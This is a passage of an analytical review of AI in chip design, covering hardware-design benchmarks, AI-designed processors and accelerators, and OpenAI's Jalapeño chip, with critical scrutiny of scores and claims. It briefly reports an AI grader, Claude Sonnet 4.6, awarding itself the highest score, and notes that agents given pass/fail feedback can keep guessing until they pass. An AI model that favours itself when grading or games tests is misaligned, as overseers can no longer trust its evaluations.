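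Repeated attempts can raise scores much further. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) reports that an agent's score rose from 47.8% after its first round to 100% on several benchmarks, including parts of CVDP, excluding one task the researchers considered faulty. That result is comparable with a first-attempt score only if the grading tests stayed hidden between rounds, because an agent that learns after each round whether it has passed can keep guessing until it does.

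For ChipBench, Yu and colleagues took 44 modules from open-source processors and online coding platforms. After synthesis, the modules average about 14 times as many cells as those in VerilogEval. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 30.7% at the first attempt. Opus scored 47.5% at repairing 89 faulty designs and 13.3% at writing reference models in Python. Engineers compare the RTL with a reference model, a separate program that predicts what the circuit should do.

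The ChipBench scores are rough. The overall figure gives equal weight to three groups of modules, one of which has only six, so solving one more of those six would add 5.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.1% on writing code, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model, scored 8.2%. Gemini's low score is more likely due to a mismatch between its answer format and the grading program than to a lack of design ability.

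### Verification

Models released since mid-2026 still do badly at verification. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 95 designs to verify, from simple logic to subsystems with more than 20,000 lines of code. An agent receives the specification and can run the design, but cannot see its code. It must list the features to check, plan the tests, and write a complete testbench with its own reference model.

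To pass, the testbench must accept the correct design, exercise enough of it, and detect faulty versions. The reference model must also make no wrong predictions. The researchers prepared ten faulty versions of each design, with errors an engineer might plausibly make. In one, a queue drops an item that matches the one before, so a testbench that never sends the same item twice in a row will miss the fault. In another, an encryption circuit fails to reset its counter when someone uses the same key again.

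GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex, passed 20 of the 95 tasks (21.1%), and Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, passed 16 (16.8%). The agents often failed because they started with an incomplete list of features and did not test behaviour they had not listed. High coverage, meaning that the tests ran most of the design's code, did not ensure that they caught the faults. The scores are low partly because the standard is strict, and an engineer might still find a failed testbench a useful start. But the tasks are within human ability, since human experts had written a testbench for each one, and all of these testbenches compiled and exceeded 90% on every coverage measure.

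The share of tests that pass can be a misleading measure of verification. In *AgentDV* (2026), language models wrote test suites for nine designs. For one, an authentication circuit, 73% of Qwen's tests passed, compared with 36% of Claude's, but Claude's tests exercised more of the design's behaviour, which is what verification needs.

### Complete systems and hidden circuits

*HSCO-Bench* (Tsai, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested hardware and software design together. It gave agents ten programs, such as image classifiers, to speed up by adding custom hardware. For each program, the agent had to find a slow part, design an accelerator (a circuit that does one kind of calculation quickly), connect it to a processor, and change the program to use it. The researchers supplied the processor, the memory and an accelerator template, then ran the resulting designs on an FPGA.

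Claude Opus 4.6 produced working systems for seven of the ten programs and GPT-5.4 for five. The other three models each produced one or none. However, a system could count as working without being any faster than the original program, and one of GPT-5.4's five added no measurable hardware. Five of Opus 4.6's systems and three of GPT-5.4's ran at least twice as fast as the original. GPT-5.4 achieved the largest speedup, a factor of 16 on a text-encoding program. The successful agents nearly always added a single type of accelerator and left most of the FPGA unused. According to Tsai and colleagues, combining several accelerators still takes experts months.

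*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could copy a circuit that they could run but not inspect. It used 18 open-source designs, including processors, an image decoder and a motor controller. The agents could set the input pins and read the outputs, and had six hours to submit a netlist that behaved identically to the original on every clock cycle. Six models made 432 attempts. The share of attempts that passed every hidden test was 12.0% when the agents knew nothing about the circuit's purpose and 14.8% when they had a short description of the circuit and its pins.

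GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored far above the other four models, but there were eight circuits that no model fully reproduced. Of the 58 successful copies, only three beat the original on power, delay and area combined, and the median copy used 52% more power. Gou and colleagues had carefully optimised the originals, so they were hard to beat.

### Physical design

A model can know a lot about chip layout without being able to operate the layout tools. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 353 tasks. The best models scored about 82% on 90 questions about basic concepts. GPT-5.5 was the best at writing scripts for two commercial place-and-route tools, but scored only 45.5% on one and 42.2% on the other. About 92% of the failed scripts used the right command with wrong or missing settings. Access to the tool's manual might prevent many of these errors.

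Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, graded the conceptual answers and gave itself the highest score, 82.6%. Three senior engineers who graded the same answers gave it 79.4% and put GPT-5.1 first with 80.2%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with script writing, where the researchers could check the answers against accepted solutions.

Li and colleagues also built a team of agents to take a design through the whole layout process. Without help, the agents failed in the first stages. With a library of scripts and advice from experienced engineers, they laid out a small processor, an encryption circuit and a network controller, and all three layouts met their timing targets and broke no drawing rules. The network controller's target was easy, since its slowest signal arrived with more than half the clock period to spare. The test also omitted a check that a factory-ready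 design needs, which confirms that the layout matches the netlist.

The same agents placed macros on five other designs. With a small model that could view images of the layout, their timing results matched or beat those of seven specialised placers, including simulated annealing and AutoDMP. The comparison did not include AlphaChip or Cadence's commercial placer.

### Analog circuits

Analog circuits, such as amplifiers and voltage regulators, work with continuously varying voltages instead of 0s and 1s. A testbench for an adder can compare each output with the one right answer, but an amplifier has to meet a list of targets for quantities such as gain, bandwidth and power. Improving one often makes another worse, so the designer must decide how much each matters. The results also shift with temperature and small manufacturing variations, so a thorough test has to cover those too.

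Yu, Torbunov and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSIZER*, present a benchmark of 24 analog and mixed circuits, including amplifiers, oscillators and filters. The circuit diagram already exists, and the task is to choose the sizes of its transistors. The researchers divide each simulated result by its target and combine the ratios into one score:

score = (product of the ratios to maximise) / (product of the ratios to minimise)

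For example, an amplifier with 1.2 times the target gain, 1.5 times the target bandwidth and 0.9 times the permitted power scores 1.2 × 1.5 / 0.9 = 2.0. Another with 0.8 times the gain, 3 times the bandwidth and 0.8 times the power scores 3.0, although its gain is too low. The benchmark therefore also requires a design to meet every target. Even then, a 10% increase in bandwidth raises the score as much as a 10% increase in gain, which may not suit the person who needs the amplifier.

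In AutoSizer, a language model analyses the circuit, estimates which transistors matter most, and chooses a range of sizes to try. A conventional optimisation program then does the numerical search by simulating candidates. The language model reviews the results and widens the search if none of them is good enough. In one amplifier with four adjustable widths and nine possible values for each, the model cut the number of combinations from 6,561 to 80 by fixing one width and narrowing the ranges of the others.

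The researchers report that AutoSizer succeeded more often and found better designs than standard optimisers and earlier language-model agents. They designed both the system and the benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The benchmark's circuits are more varied than those earlier agents worked on, which were mostly amplifiers, but people still chose the circuits and set the targets.

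### Which stages models do best

The table shows the best model's result on several tests. Results for question-answering and code-writing tasks are from the model's first attempt.

| Task | Benchmark | Best model | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing small modules | Three existing benchmarks | GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.7–99.4% | *BEHAVE* |
| Writing and correcting harder RTL | CVDP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.6% | Yubeaton and colleagues |
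| Repairing a faulty module | ChipBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.5% | Yu and colleagues |
| Building a working accelerated system | HSCO-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | Tsai and colleagues |
| Verifying a design | DVBench | GPT-6 Astra | 21.1% | Qian and colleagues |
| Writing place-and-route scripts | PDAGENT-BENCH | GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | Li and colleagues |

The rows differ in difficulty and in the age of the models, so the table gives only a rough ranking of the stages. Comparing one model's results within one benchmark is more reliable. On both CVDP and ChipBench, the leading models did better at debugging than at writing code, and much worse at the parts of verification that require working out the correct behaviour independently. The DVBench result suggests that newer models still have this weakness. Debugging may look easier than it is in practice, because in ChipBench the model is told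 that the module contains a bug. Analog sizing does not fit into the table because its main score measures quality rather than a pass rate.

### How far to trust the scores

A model may have seen a problem or its solution during training, which raises its score without showing that it could solve a new problem. VerilogEval takes problems from HDLBits, a public practice site, and ChipBench also uses public code. The CVDP problems were new in 2025, but Nvidia has published them, so later models may have trained on them. DVBench offers more protection because experts wrote much of each task and the agents cannot see the design's code, but many of the underlying designs are on GitHub.

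The effect of contamination is hard to measure. Contamination could explain why GPT-5.6 Terra scored lower on BEHAVE's new benchmark than on the older ones, but the new problems may simply be harder. In Gou and colleagues' test, agents matched an average of 30.9% of the circuit's behaviour when given a description of its purpose, compared with 24.6% without one. The description may have helped them choose better experiments or recall the published source code. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing how a familiar circuit behaves and testing whether the model copies the new behaviour or the old.

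Another weakness is the small size of the problems. Zang and colleagues compare relying on VerilogEval to judging an aircraft engineer by their ability to fold paper planes. They recommend system-level benchmarks instead and name RTLLM as one, but RTLLM's modules are also short. Even CVDP gives the model only the files relevant to the task, which an engineer on a real project would first have to find.

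A testbench can also pass a faulty design. ChipBench runs hand-written tests and more than 1,000 random inputs on each module. If a bug appears for one input in a million, 1,000 random inputs have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. The hand-written tests might catch it, but only if their author thought of that case.

Small errors matter more in chips than in most software because correcting a manufactured chip can require new masks. If a 95% benchmark score meant that each of a chip's 50 modules had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the whole chip would work only about 8% of the time. In Gou and colleagues' test, 16 submissions scored above 99% for behaviour but failed at least one case. Failing designs received no credit for power, speed or area, but could still get nearly half the marks of a perfect copy, even though a factory customer would probably reject them all.

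Researchers can apply much stricter checks. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had agents add features to BOOM, an open-source processor. The modified processor then ran a standard set of programs to completion, executing more than 25 trillion instructions. These programs test only a sample of what the processor could do, but they would expose many rare faults that a short testbench would miss.

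## Case reports of whole processors designed by AI

Several teams report that an AI system designed a whole processor from test data, a page of instructions or a specification, whereas Cui and colleagues' agents added features to BOOM, a processor that people had designed. The best-documented case, Enlightenment-1, is a manufactured chip. Most of the others exist only as layouts, simulations or FPGA configurations, and nearly all the evidence comes from the teams themselves.

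### Enlightenment-1: learning from examples

A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Enlightenment-1 to the factory in December 2021, before language models could write much hardware code. It is a 32-bit processor that uses RISC-V, an instruction set anyone may use for free. Shuyao Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples*, describe a program that designed the processor's logic. The program started with no RTL code, only examples that each paired some input bits with the output bits a correct processor would produce.

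The processor has 1,789 input bits, which presumably include the contents of its registers, since its response depends on what they hold. These bits allow about 10^538 combinations, too many for any list of examples to cover. The program received fewer than 2^40 examples (about a trillion) and had to infer the response to every other combination.

It did this with a Binary Speculation Diagram. An ordinary binary decision diagram represents a circuit as a series of questions about its inputs, each with the answer 0 or 1. The speculative version starts with a guess and adds questions until the guesses are good enough. The full adder's carry output, which is 1 when at least two of a, b and cin are 1, is a small enough case to work through. The diagram begins as the constant 0, which is right for four of the eight input combinations. The program then splits the function on one input, using an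 identity known as Boole's expansion:

F = (not a) · F(a=0) + a · F(a=1)

The carry usually equals a, and guessing that it always does gives the right answer for six of the eight combinations. Splitting both halves on b settles the cases where a and b are equal. In the two remaining cases the carry equals cin, so the program can merge them, and one more split makes all eight answers right. The merge reduces the number of questions from five to four. The split on b did not improve the accuracy, which fits the group's first theorem, that a split never makes the diagram less accurate but may leave its accuracy unchanged.

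Merging matters far more in a processor, where the diagram could otherwise double in size with every split. The program looks for parts of the circuit that are likely to merge by measuring how much they could share:

Dist(f, g) = C(f) + C(g) − C(f, g)

C is the number of nodes a diagram needs. For the top two output bits of an 8-bit adder, separate diagrams need 43 and 23 nodes and a joint one needs 46, so the distance is 43 + 23 − 46 = 20. Despite the name, a larger distance means the two functions have more in common.

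The program cannot prove that two functions are identical, because it has only examples. It compares them on a sample of up to a million inputs and merges them if they agree on all of these. Two functions that differ only on a rare input could therefore be merged by mistake. The group's second theorem limits this risk. After T merges, each based on K samples, the probability that the finished design is wrong on more than a fraction δ of inputs is at most:

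T / (K × δ)

The group wanted δ to be about 10^−13. With a million samples, the limit for a single merge is then 1 / (10^6 × 10^−13), or ten million. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings. The true error could still be tiny, but only testing can show that.

Whenever the design failed a test, the program drew more examples and refined the diagram. The final version was right on more than 99.99999999999% of the validation tests, a standard the group based on Intel's verification of the Pentium 4, which used a billion tests of 10,000 instructions each. The whole process took less than five hours on 68 servers. Commercial tools and scripts then produced a 65 nm layout, and the group checked the netlist on FPGAs before tape-out. The manufactured chip runs at 300 MHz. It has run SPEC CINT2000, a standard set of test programs, and booted Linux, which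 is a demanding check because one wrong result can crash an operating system.

### How much of Enlightenment-1 the program designed

Shuyao Cheng and colleagues describe the process as free of human involvement and about 1,000 times faster than human design. They compare five hours of computing with roughly 5,000 hours of human work on an equivalent processor. The comparison leaves out the time the group spent developing the method, and the layout and manufacturing that followed.

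People also defined the RISC-V instructions, and each example needed a known correct answer. The group took its examples from randomly generated tests and existing programs, both of which engineers already use for verification. The method replaces writing and debugging RTL code, but it cannot design a processor with a new instruction set until somebody has a way to work out what that processor should do.

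For the same reason, the group's claim that the program discovered the von Neumann architecture is weak. The learned circuit contains a control unit and an arithmetic unit, as ordinary processors do. But the examples came from an instruction set that people designed for such machines, so almost any circuit that reproduced them would have to decode instructions and do arithmetic.

The paper gives the size of the design as 4,272,680 gates, but this count probably refers to the learned diagram before synthesis tools simplified it. The manufactured core is much smaller than the number suggests. It covers about 0.28 mm², so that many gates would mean 15 in every square micrometre, and a single gate in a 65 nm process takes up roughly one square micrometre.

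On Dhrystone, a small test program, the chip performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991. The 486SX ran at 33 MHz or less, so if Enlightenment-1 ran at its full 300 MHz, it did at most about a ninth as much work per clock cycle. The group addressed this weakness in later work under the name QiMeng. QiMeng-CPU-v2, reported in 2025, is superscalar, meaning that it can carry out several instructions in one clock cycle. The design method extends the diagrams to predict data that one instruction needs from another. The group compared the processor's performance to that of Arm's Cortex-A53, widely used in phones in the 2010s.

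A language model helped design a manufactured processor in 2023. Shuyao Cheng and colleagues list it as an 8-bit processor of 999 gates, which Blocklove and colleagues taped out that May. Human engineers guided the model constantly, working through the design with it in conversation.

### Design Conductor: from a brief to a layout

By the end of 2025, an agent could do much more of this work alone. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that the agent from their company, Verkor, took 12 hours to turn a 219-word brief into a finished layout for a processor called VerCore.

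The short brief specifies a RISC-V processor with a five-stage pipeline, which executes one instruction while decoding the next and fetching a third. It sets a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz and a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction on average. It also names the layout tools and requires the agent to compare its processor with Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator. So people had made the main architectural decisions and chosen the standard for correctness.

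The agent first wrote a design proposal describing what each pipeline stage would do. A second agent reviewed parts of it by tracing instructions through the pipeline one cycle at a time. For the multiplier, it worked through seven situations, such as two multiplications in a row, and found two major concerns and three minor ones. The first agent then wrote the modules with a testbench for each, assembled them, and ran test programs on the complete processor. After each instruction, a testbench compared the processor's registers and memory accesses with Spike's.

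One of these comparisons exposed a bug in the pipeline. By the time the processor executed a jump to a later address, it had already fetched the instruction immediately after the jump. It should have discarded that instruction, which is known as flushing the pipeline, but carried it out instead. As a result, the processor's third register write was 0x300c to x5, while Spike's was 0x3224 to x2.

To find the cause, the agent converted the recorded signals into a table and wrote a Python script to search it. It found that the signal indicating the jump was correct, but the flush did not work. Its proposal had called for the flush, so the mistake was in the code rather than the plan. The agent corrected the code and reran the tests.

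Once all the test programs passed, the agent worked on making the processor faster. It laid out several versions in full and used the timing reports to revise the RTL. Verkor stopped the run when it had used its allotted computing. The best version by then reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target. Its core occupies 2,809 µm², excluding the caches, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a small test program for processors.

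Krishna and colleagues compare that score with an Intel Celeron laptop processor from around 2011. The comparison probably overstates VerCore's relative performance. The Celeron's score came from a real machine, which sometimes has to wait for its memory. The published part of VerCore's design proposal describes caches that respond within the same clock cycle, and does not list cache misses among the reasons the pipeline might wait.

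Verkor describes the layout as ready for tape-out, but the agent produced it with ASAP7, a predictive 7 nm design kit, so VerCore would need a new layout for a real process before anyone could make it. Its speed might change considerably with the new layout.

The agent also made mistakes that an experienced designer would probably have avoided. It once treated Verilog like ordinary software, reasoning that fewer lines of dependent code would make the circuit faster. Another time, it began lengthening the pipeline to fix a timing problem that had a simpler cause. When the brief had no limit on cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced a much slower processor. Timing reports usually led it to correct such errors, but Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects will still need to guide the system.

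### What "Linux-capable" rests on

The full title of the VerCore report calls the processor Linux-capable, but the report does not describe an attempt to boot Linux or any other operating system. The test programs named in it are CoreMark and MD5, which calculates a kind of digital fingerprint for a file, and both can run without an operating system.

VerCore appears to lack two features that Linux normally needs. The first is interrupts, signals that make the processor pause its current program to handle something else, such as a timer. Verkor's brief lists the processor's external signals as a clock, a reset and connections to two caches, with no interrupt input. Standard Linux kernels for RISC-V also use atomic instructions, which read and change a value in memory without letting anything else intervene. Enlightenment-1 has these instructions, but the instruction set Verkor lists for VerCore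 does not include them.

An engineer could add the missing parts, but that is true of almost any small RISC-V processor. The published evidence shows that VerCore works as a processor core in simulation, but it does not support the claim about Linux, whereas Enlightenment-1 did run Linux.

### A similar result on one workstation

Verkor keeps its agent's internal design secret, so outsiders could not easily tell how much the result depended on that design. Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, reached a similar result with publicly available tools. Hsu, who had no institutional affiliation, used Anthropic's Sonnet model through the standard Claude Code program on one workstation.

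Hsu reports four runs. The first two produced layouts of a simple RISC-V processor and a five-stage version in SkyWater's 130 nm process, at 100 MHz. Both layouts passed the design-rule check. The third run moved the five-stage design to ASAP7 and reached about 1.5 GHz at the first attempt. The fourth raised this to 1.55 GHz by adjusting the sizes of the cells. The four runs took 2 hours 34 minutes in total, and the model usage would have cost $9.80 at Anthropic's usual prices.

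The checks were well chosen. Hsu first tested the simple processor against the definition of the instruction set, then compared the pipelined processor with the simple one, instruction by instruction, and finally simulated the gates in each finished layout. All 40 programs in a standard test suite passed at every stage.

Hsu's result is not an exact reproduction of Verkor's. Hsu's processor has a higher clock rate, but it lacks multiplication instructions and the abstract gives no CoreMark score, so it may not be faster. Still, the result makes it much less likely that Verkor's was a fluke or required special resources, because it shows that an agent anyone can rent can produce a small, conventional RISC-V processor.

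It is harder to judge how much of this is design rather than recall. Five-stage RISC-V processors are a standard teaching example, and many are available online. The models may have learned from them, which is the same contamination problem that affects benchmarks. Verkor reports that its agent rediscovered the critical path of an early MIPS processor, whose pipeline textbooks have described for decades.

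### VerTQ: a less familiar design

Verkor's next project partly addresses the contamination problem. In May 2026, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reported in *Design Conductor 2.0* that a new version of their agent, using models released in April, had designed an accelerator called VerTQ in about 80 hours. They knew of no existing hardware for the same task. They acknowledge the contamination criticism in a footnote, though they call it "a specious point".

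VerTQ speeds up language models. As a model produces text, it stores numerical records of everything it has read and written so far, and uses them to produce each new word. Google's TurboQuant, a method for compressing these records, had been described mathematically and in software. VerTQ compresses the records in hardware to less than a quarter of their size and computes with them without decompressing them first.

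The human input was again short, but less prescriptive than for VerCore. Verkor supplied the research papers and a software version of TurboQuant, and specified the FPGA and a clock rate of 125 MHz. It suggested placing the accelerator in front of the memory but let the agent decide the structure. The agent chose how to divide the circuit among the FPGA's separate pieces of silicon and built its own arithmetic units for the ranges of numbers that language models produce.

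One of these units, which calculates exponentials, approximated the function with a polynomial that was too inaccurate for some inputs. The agent replaced the polynomial with a fifth-degree one. Errors like this are hard to distinguish from ordinary rounding, because the hardware uses less precise numbers than the reference software and their results never match exactly. The agent had to trace each difference to its cause and decide whether it was acceptable.

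The largest test ran all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with a context of only 64 tokens, or word fragments. Krishna and colleagues say they had too few simulation servers to test a longer context, and mention 32,000 tokens as a length that a larger system could test. The testing could therefore have missed faults that appear only in longer texts, such as a counter overflowing or rounding errors accumulating.

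The design went through the FPGA's place-and-route tools, but Verkor does not report running it on a board. The brief specified simulation first and the physical connection later. It is also unclear which version the agent laid out. The headline figure of 5,129 arithmetic units is for a version with eight attention decoders, the circuits that read the stored records. The report gives only approximate resource counts for that version but exact counts for a version with one decoder, which suggests that the finished layout is of the smaller design.

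The three other designs in the report are parts of chips rather than processors. One is a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit floating-point numbers. Verkor says the agent got it to run at 896 MHz on an FPGA, a higher clock rate than a comparable commercial unit from Xilinx. The agent tested it on 918,000 pairs of numbers, a tiny fraction of the 2^64 possible pairs.

People still intervened in these projects. Verkor first asked for the floating-point unit to run at 500 MHz, then changed the chip and raised the target to 800 MHz. It also changed VerTQ's timing target after the agent had finished a first version. The simplest change to an existing design was adding a way to sum data inside a network switch, and the engineers wrote detailed instructions for it on packet formats, buffers and priorities. Krishna and colleagues now consider human review the main bottleneck and recommend that designers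 think through speed, power and area before the agent starts.

### Redwood: running on an FPGA

Architect Labs, a company in Palo Alto, has a larger accelerator working in hardware. In June 2026 it announced $24 million in funding to speed up custom chip design with AI, according to Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell* (2026). It therefore has a strong commercial interest in the results it reports.

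Its first design, Redwood, came out in August. It runs language models on robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), claims that its AI system then produced everything below that level in less than two weeks, including the RTL, the test environments, formal proofs, and the software that controls the chip. After a change to the specification, the system could check the new version and load it onto hardware within 48 hours.

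According to the paper, every block reached 95% coverage. The DVBench results showed that coverage alone is a weak guarantee. These figures also describe each block separately, and mistakes often occur where blocks meet. The formal proofs and hardware tests are better evidence, though the proof tool is the company's own.

An FPGA version, Redwood Nano, runs versions of Llama and Qwen with billions of parameters. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that Redwood Nano operates at 250 MHz on an AMD chip. This is a more thorough test than VerTQ received, because running a whole language model on hardware exercises the design for far longer than a simulation can.

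The evidence for Redwood's advantage over Nvidia is weaker. Architect Labs claims that Redwood would be 1.75 times as fast as a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots, and use about 47% less power. The Nvidia figures are measurements, but the company estimated Redwood's from the FPGA version, assuming a chip made in Samsung's 8 nm process. FPGAs use much of their power on the circuitry that makes them reconfigurable, so their power use is a poor guide to that of a manufactured chip. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, describes the project as still "a prototype and a projection".

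Competing chips will also have improved by the time anyone can buy a Redwood chip. Buntz notes that Nvidia has announced a successor to the Jetson for the first half of 2027, with twice the performance of an improved version of the current model.

The paper also reports that a Qwen model running on Redwood helped to design the next Redwood, and calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement. The hardware improved its own design in an important sense only if the company could not have obtained Qwen's contribution as easily by running the same model on an ordinary processor.

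### Frostbite: a new instruction set

Enlightenment-1 and VerCore both implement RISC-V. In November 2026, Architect Labs announced Frostbite, a processor for which AI agents also designed the instruction set. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* describes how they did it.

The human team first chose the programs that the processor should run well. The agents then read research papers, tried out ideas in Python, and settled on interaction nets, a model of computation from 1990. An interaction net represents a program as a graph, and the processor runs the program by repeatedly replacing a pair of connected nodes according to a fixed rule. The pairs ready for replacement never overlap, so the processor can replace them in any order, or all at once, and get the same answer.

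Architect Labs gives the example of placing five queens on a 5 × 5 chessboard so that none attacks another. As an interaction net, the search takes 3,183 small operations, but the longest sequence that must happen in order has only 262, so on average about 12 operations can run at once. A conventional processor has to find operations it can run in parallel while the program is running, which uses power. Frostbite spreads the work over small units called tiles, each with its own memory.

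The agents first described the processor in a 141-page document, which the company discarded after the first RTL version because many of the document's numbers were physically unrealistic. The agents then wrote the specification in ASL, a formal language that can be translated into Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. According to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*, the checks on the processor's 31 hardware blocks took more than 800,000 lines of Lean code, but proofs of that length could still miss behaviour that matters.

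To try ideas quickly, the agents used a software model of the chip that ran about 200 times faster than an RTL simulation. The model's power estimates were initially off by as much as nearly 250%, so an automated process adjusted the model until it matched the circuit design to within 5%. Agents then proposed 58 changes, tested each in the model and in the circuit, and kept 37. One result was that an idle tile could take work from a busy neighbour. The company says no human specified this behaviour. The technique, called work stealing, has been common in parallel software since the 1990s, so it could have been in the AI models' training data.

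The company tested a cluster of four tiles against a conventional core, which it says it cannot name for legal reasons. The results are for performance per watt.

| Programs | Frostbite compared with the other core |
|---|---|
| All 25 | 4.59 times |
| 10 used to tune the design | 6.02 times |
| 15 held back until the final test | 3.83 times |
| Best result, image convolution (held back) | 23.12 times |
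| Worst result, recursive Fibonacci (held back) | 1.15 times |

The agents could not tune the design to the 15 programs that were held back, so 3.83 is the fairer estimate. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of any one extreme result. Without the convolution program, the average for the other 14 would still be about 3.4.

The choice of core to compare Frostbite with matters more. The one used takes up a similar area, but it is a single core with a fairly simple design, and many of Frostbite's gains come from doing work in parallel. A conventional chip with several small cores might narrow the gap. Tom's Hardware reports that Architect Labs plans to compare Frostbite with multicore and more sophisticated processors, using standard benchmarks. IlSoftware.it's *Frostbite, nuova CPU promette 4,59 volte più efficienza* points out that the existing figures come from the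 company's own tests, not an independent evaluation.

All of these figures also come from a simulated 7 nm design. Frostbite reached 800 MHz in early synthesis but only 500 MHz in the final layout, more than a third slower. If Redwood lost the same proportion of its speed in becoming a real chip, its projected 75% lead over the Jetson would shrink to about 9%.

A general-purpose processor also needs software. Frostbite does not have an operating system yet, but the company is planning one, as well as an FPGA version that outsiders can try. Hardwareluxx thinks Frostbite is more plausible, at least at first, as a specialised processor for highly parallel work.

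### What these cases can establish

| Design | What people supplied | Main checks | Physical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlightenment-1 | RISC-V definition, test examples | Validation tests, FPGA, Linux | Manufactured chip, 65 nm |
| VerCore | 219-word brief, Spike simulator | Comparison with Spike | Layout, predictive 7 nm |
| Hsu's processors | RISC-V task, standard tests | 40 test programs, gate-level simulation | Layouts, 130 nm and predictive 7 nm |
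| VerTQ | Short brief, papers, software version | Simulation with a context of 64 | FPGA layout |
| Redwood | Specification by two architects | 95% coverage per block, formal proofs | Running on an FPGA |
| Frostbite | Test programs and goals | Machine-checked specification, simulation | Simulated 7 nm layout |

The results in every row come from the people who made the design. Reviewers for a scientific conference accepted the Enlightenment-1 paper, but peer reviewers do not normally test a chip themselves. Hsu's work comes closest to outside confirmation, but it confirms only that tasks like the one Verkor set are feasible.

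Even so, a random or badly flawed circuit would almost never boot Linux or run a language model, so luck is very unlikely to explain Enlightenment-1 or Redwood Nano. If the teams have reported honestly, AI systems can already do most of the work of turning a specification into a layout for processors of modest size. Frostbite suggests that they can also choose an architecture once people have decided what it should be good at.

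The cases are little evidence of how often such attempts fail. Krishna and colleagues tested their second system on many design tasks but published only four, so nobody outside the company knows whether the rest went equally well. Hsu reports four successes in four runs, but an agent that succeeded half the time would do that about 6% of the time. The runs were also not independent, since the last two reused an earlier design.

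A company's own comparison cannot establish that its processor is better than the alternatives, because the company chooses the rival processor, the test programs and the assumptions. Publishing the design would let other people make those choices. Verkor has promised to release VerCore's RTL and layout scripts, and Architect Labs plans to release Frostbite's RTL and instruction set. With these, an outside engineer could run new tests in simulation within days, long before a factory made either chip.

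Manufacturing Redwood would test the remaining assumptions about its speed and power. Tom's Hardware reports that Architect Labs is working towards having TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, build it. A much smaller project has already sent its design for manufacture. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing AI agents in evenings and at weekends, designed a circuit and submitted it to a community shuttle, a manufacturing run shared by many small projects. That person used consumer AI products and finished within five weeks of starting in July 2026. Cheap access to a factory would let far more people test whether their AI-designed circuits work, and failures, if reported, would be as informative as successes.

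## Production chips: company records and engineer surveys

A company that makes a chip for sale or for its own data centres risks more than a team that stops at a layout or an FPGA, so its engineers have good reason to use AI only where they can check the result. One of the fullest public records of how engineers do this is about Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which runs trained language models to answer users' requests.

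Jalapeño is far larger than VerCore. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it has 64 cores, each paired with its own slice of fast memory, and a power rating of 700 watts. Up to 2,048 of the chips can work together as one system. In late August 2026, the chip was running in OpenAI's laboratories but had not entered service. OpenAI plans to start deploying it at the end of the year, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

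### Who designed what

OpenAI designed the overall system, including the calculating circuits, the memory hierarchy and the network between chips. Broadcom, an established chip company, worked mainly on the physical design and manufacturing, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, contributed the boards and racks. OpenAI's team averaged fewer than 100 people, but this figure appears to exclude Broadcom's engineers and so to understate the human work.

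Most of the RTL was new, although Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said the chip reuses some existing interface circuits. More than half of the core's code is in XLS, an open-source hardware language that began at Google. XLS lets an engineer describe a component in something close to ordinary software, which a compiler turns into Verilog. For example, an engineer can write a multiplication followed by an addition as a single function, and the compiler assigns each part of the calculation to a clock cycle. To try a different arrangement, the engineer may only need to change a setting, whereas in Verilog they would have to move the registers by hand.

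XLS also suited the language models. Chris Leary, an OpenAI engineer, said in Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* that AI was much better at anything that looked like software. Engineers asked the models to analyse, change or write parts of the design, then checked the results. OpenAI says AI shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, but gives no figures for bugs found or hours saved in verification.

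AI contributed much less to the physical design, which still depended heavily on Broadcom and human engineers. Before tape-out, the team ran the usual commercial sign-off checks. Static timing analysis adds up the delays along every path to confirm that each signal arrives in time, and another check detects interference between neighbouring wires. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Ho says there is "no real alternative today" to these standard tools.

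Infobae reports that the team began the project with models such as o3 and ended with unreleased ones, some of them specialised in chip design. Early versions of GPT-6 Astra could work directly in Verilog and were close to operating some design tools without help. OpenAI has not disclosed which model did which task, so nobody outside the company can repeat the work with the same models.

### How long it took

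OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of its Jalapeño chip drew attention mainly for how quickly the chip was developed. OpenAI (2026) said it believed the nine-month development was the fastest ever for a high-performance custom chip. Other accounts give 16 months or "less than 20". These figures are consistent once the start and end points of each are specified.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team and planning the chip |
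| Late 2024 | The team settles on an architectural concept |
| February 2025 | Engineers begin writing RTL |
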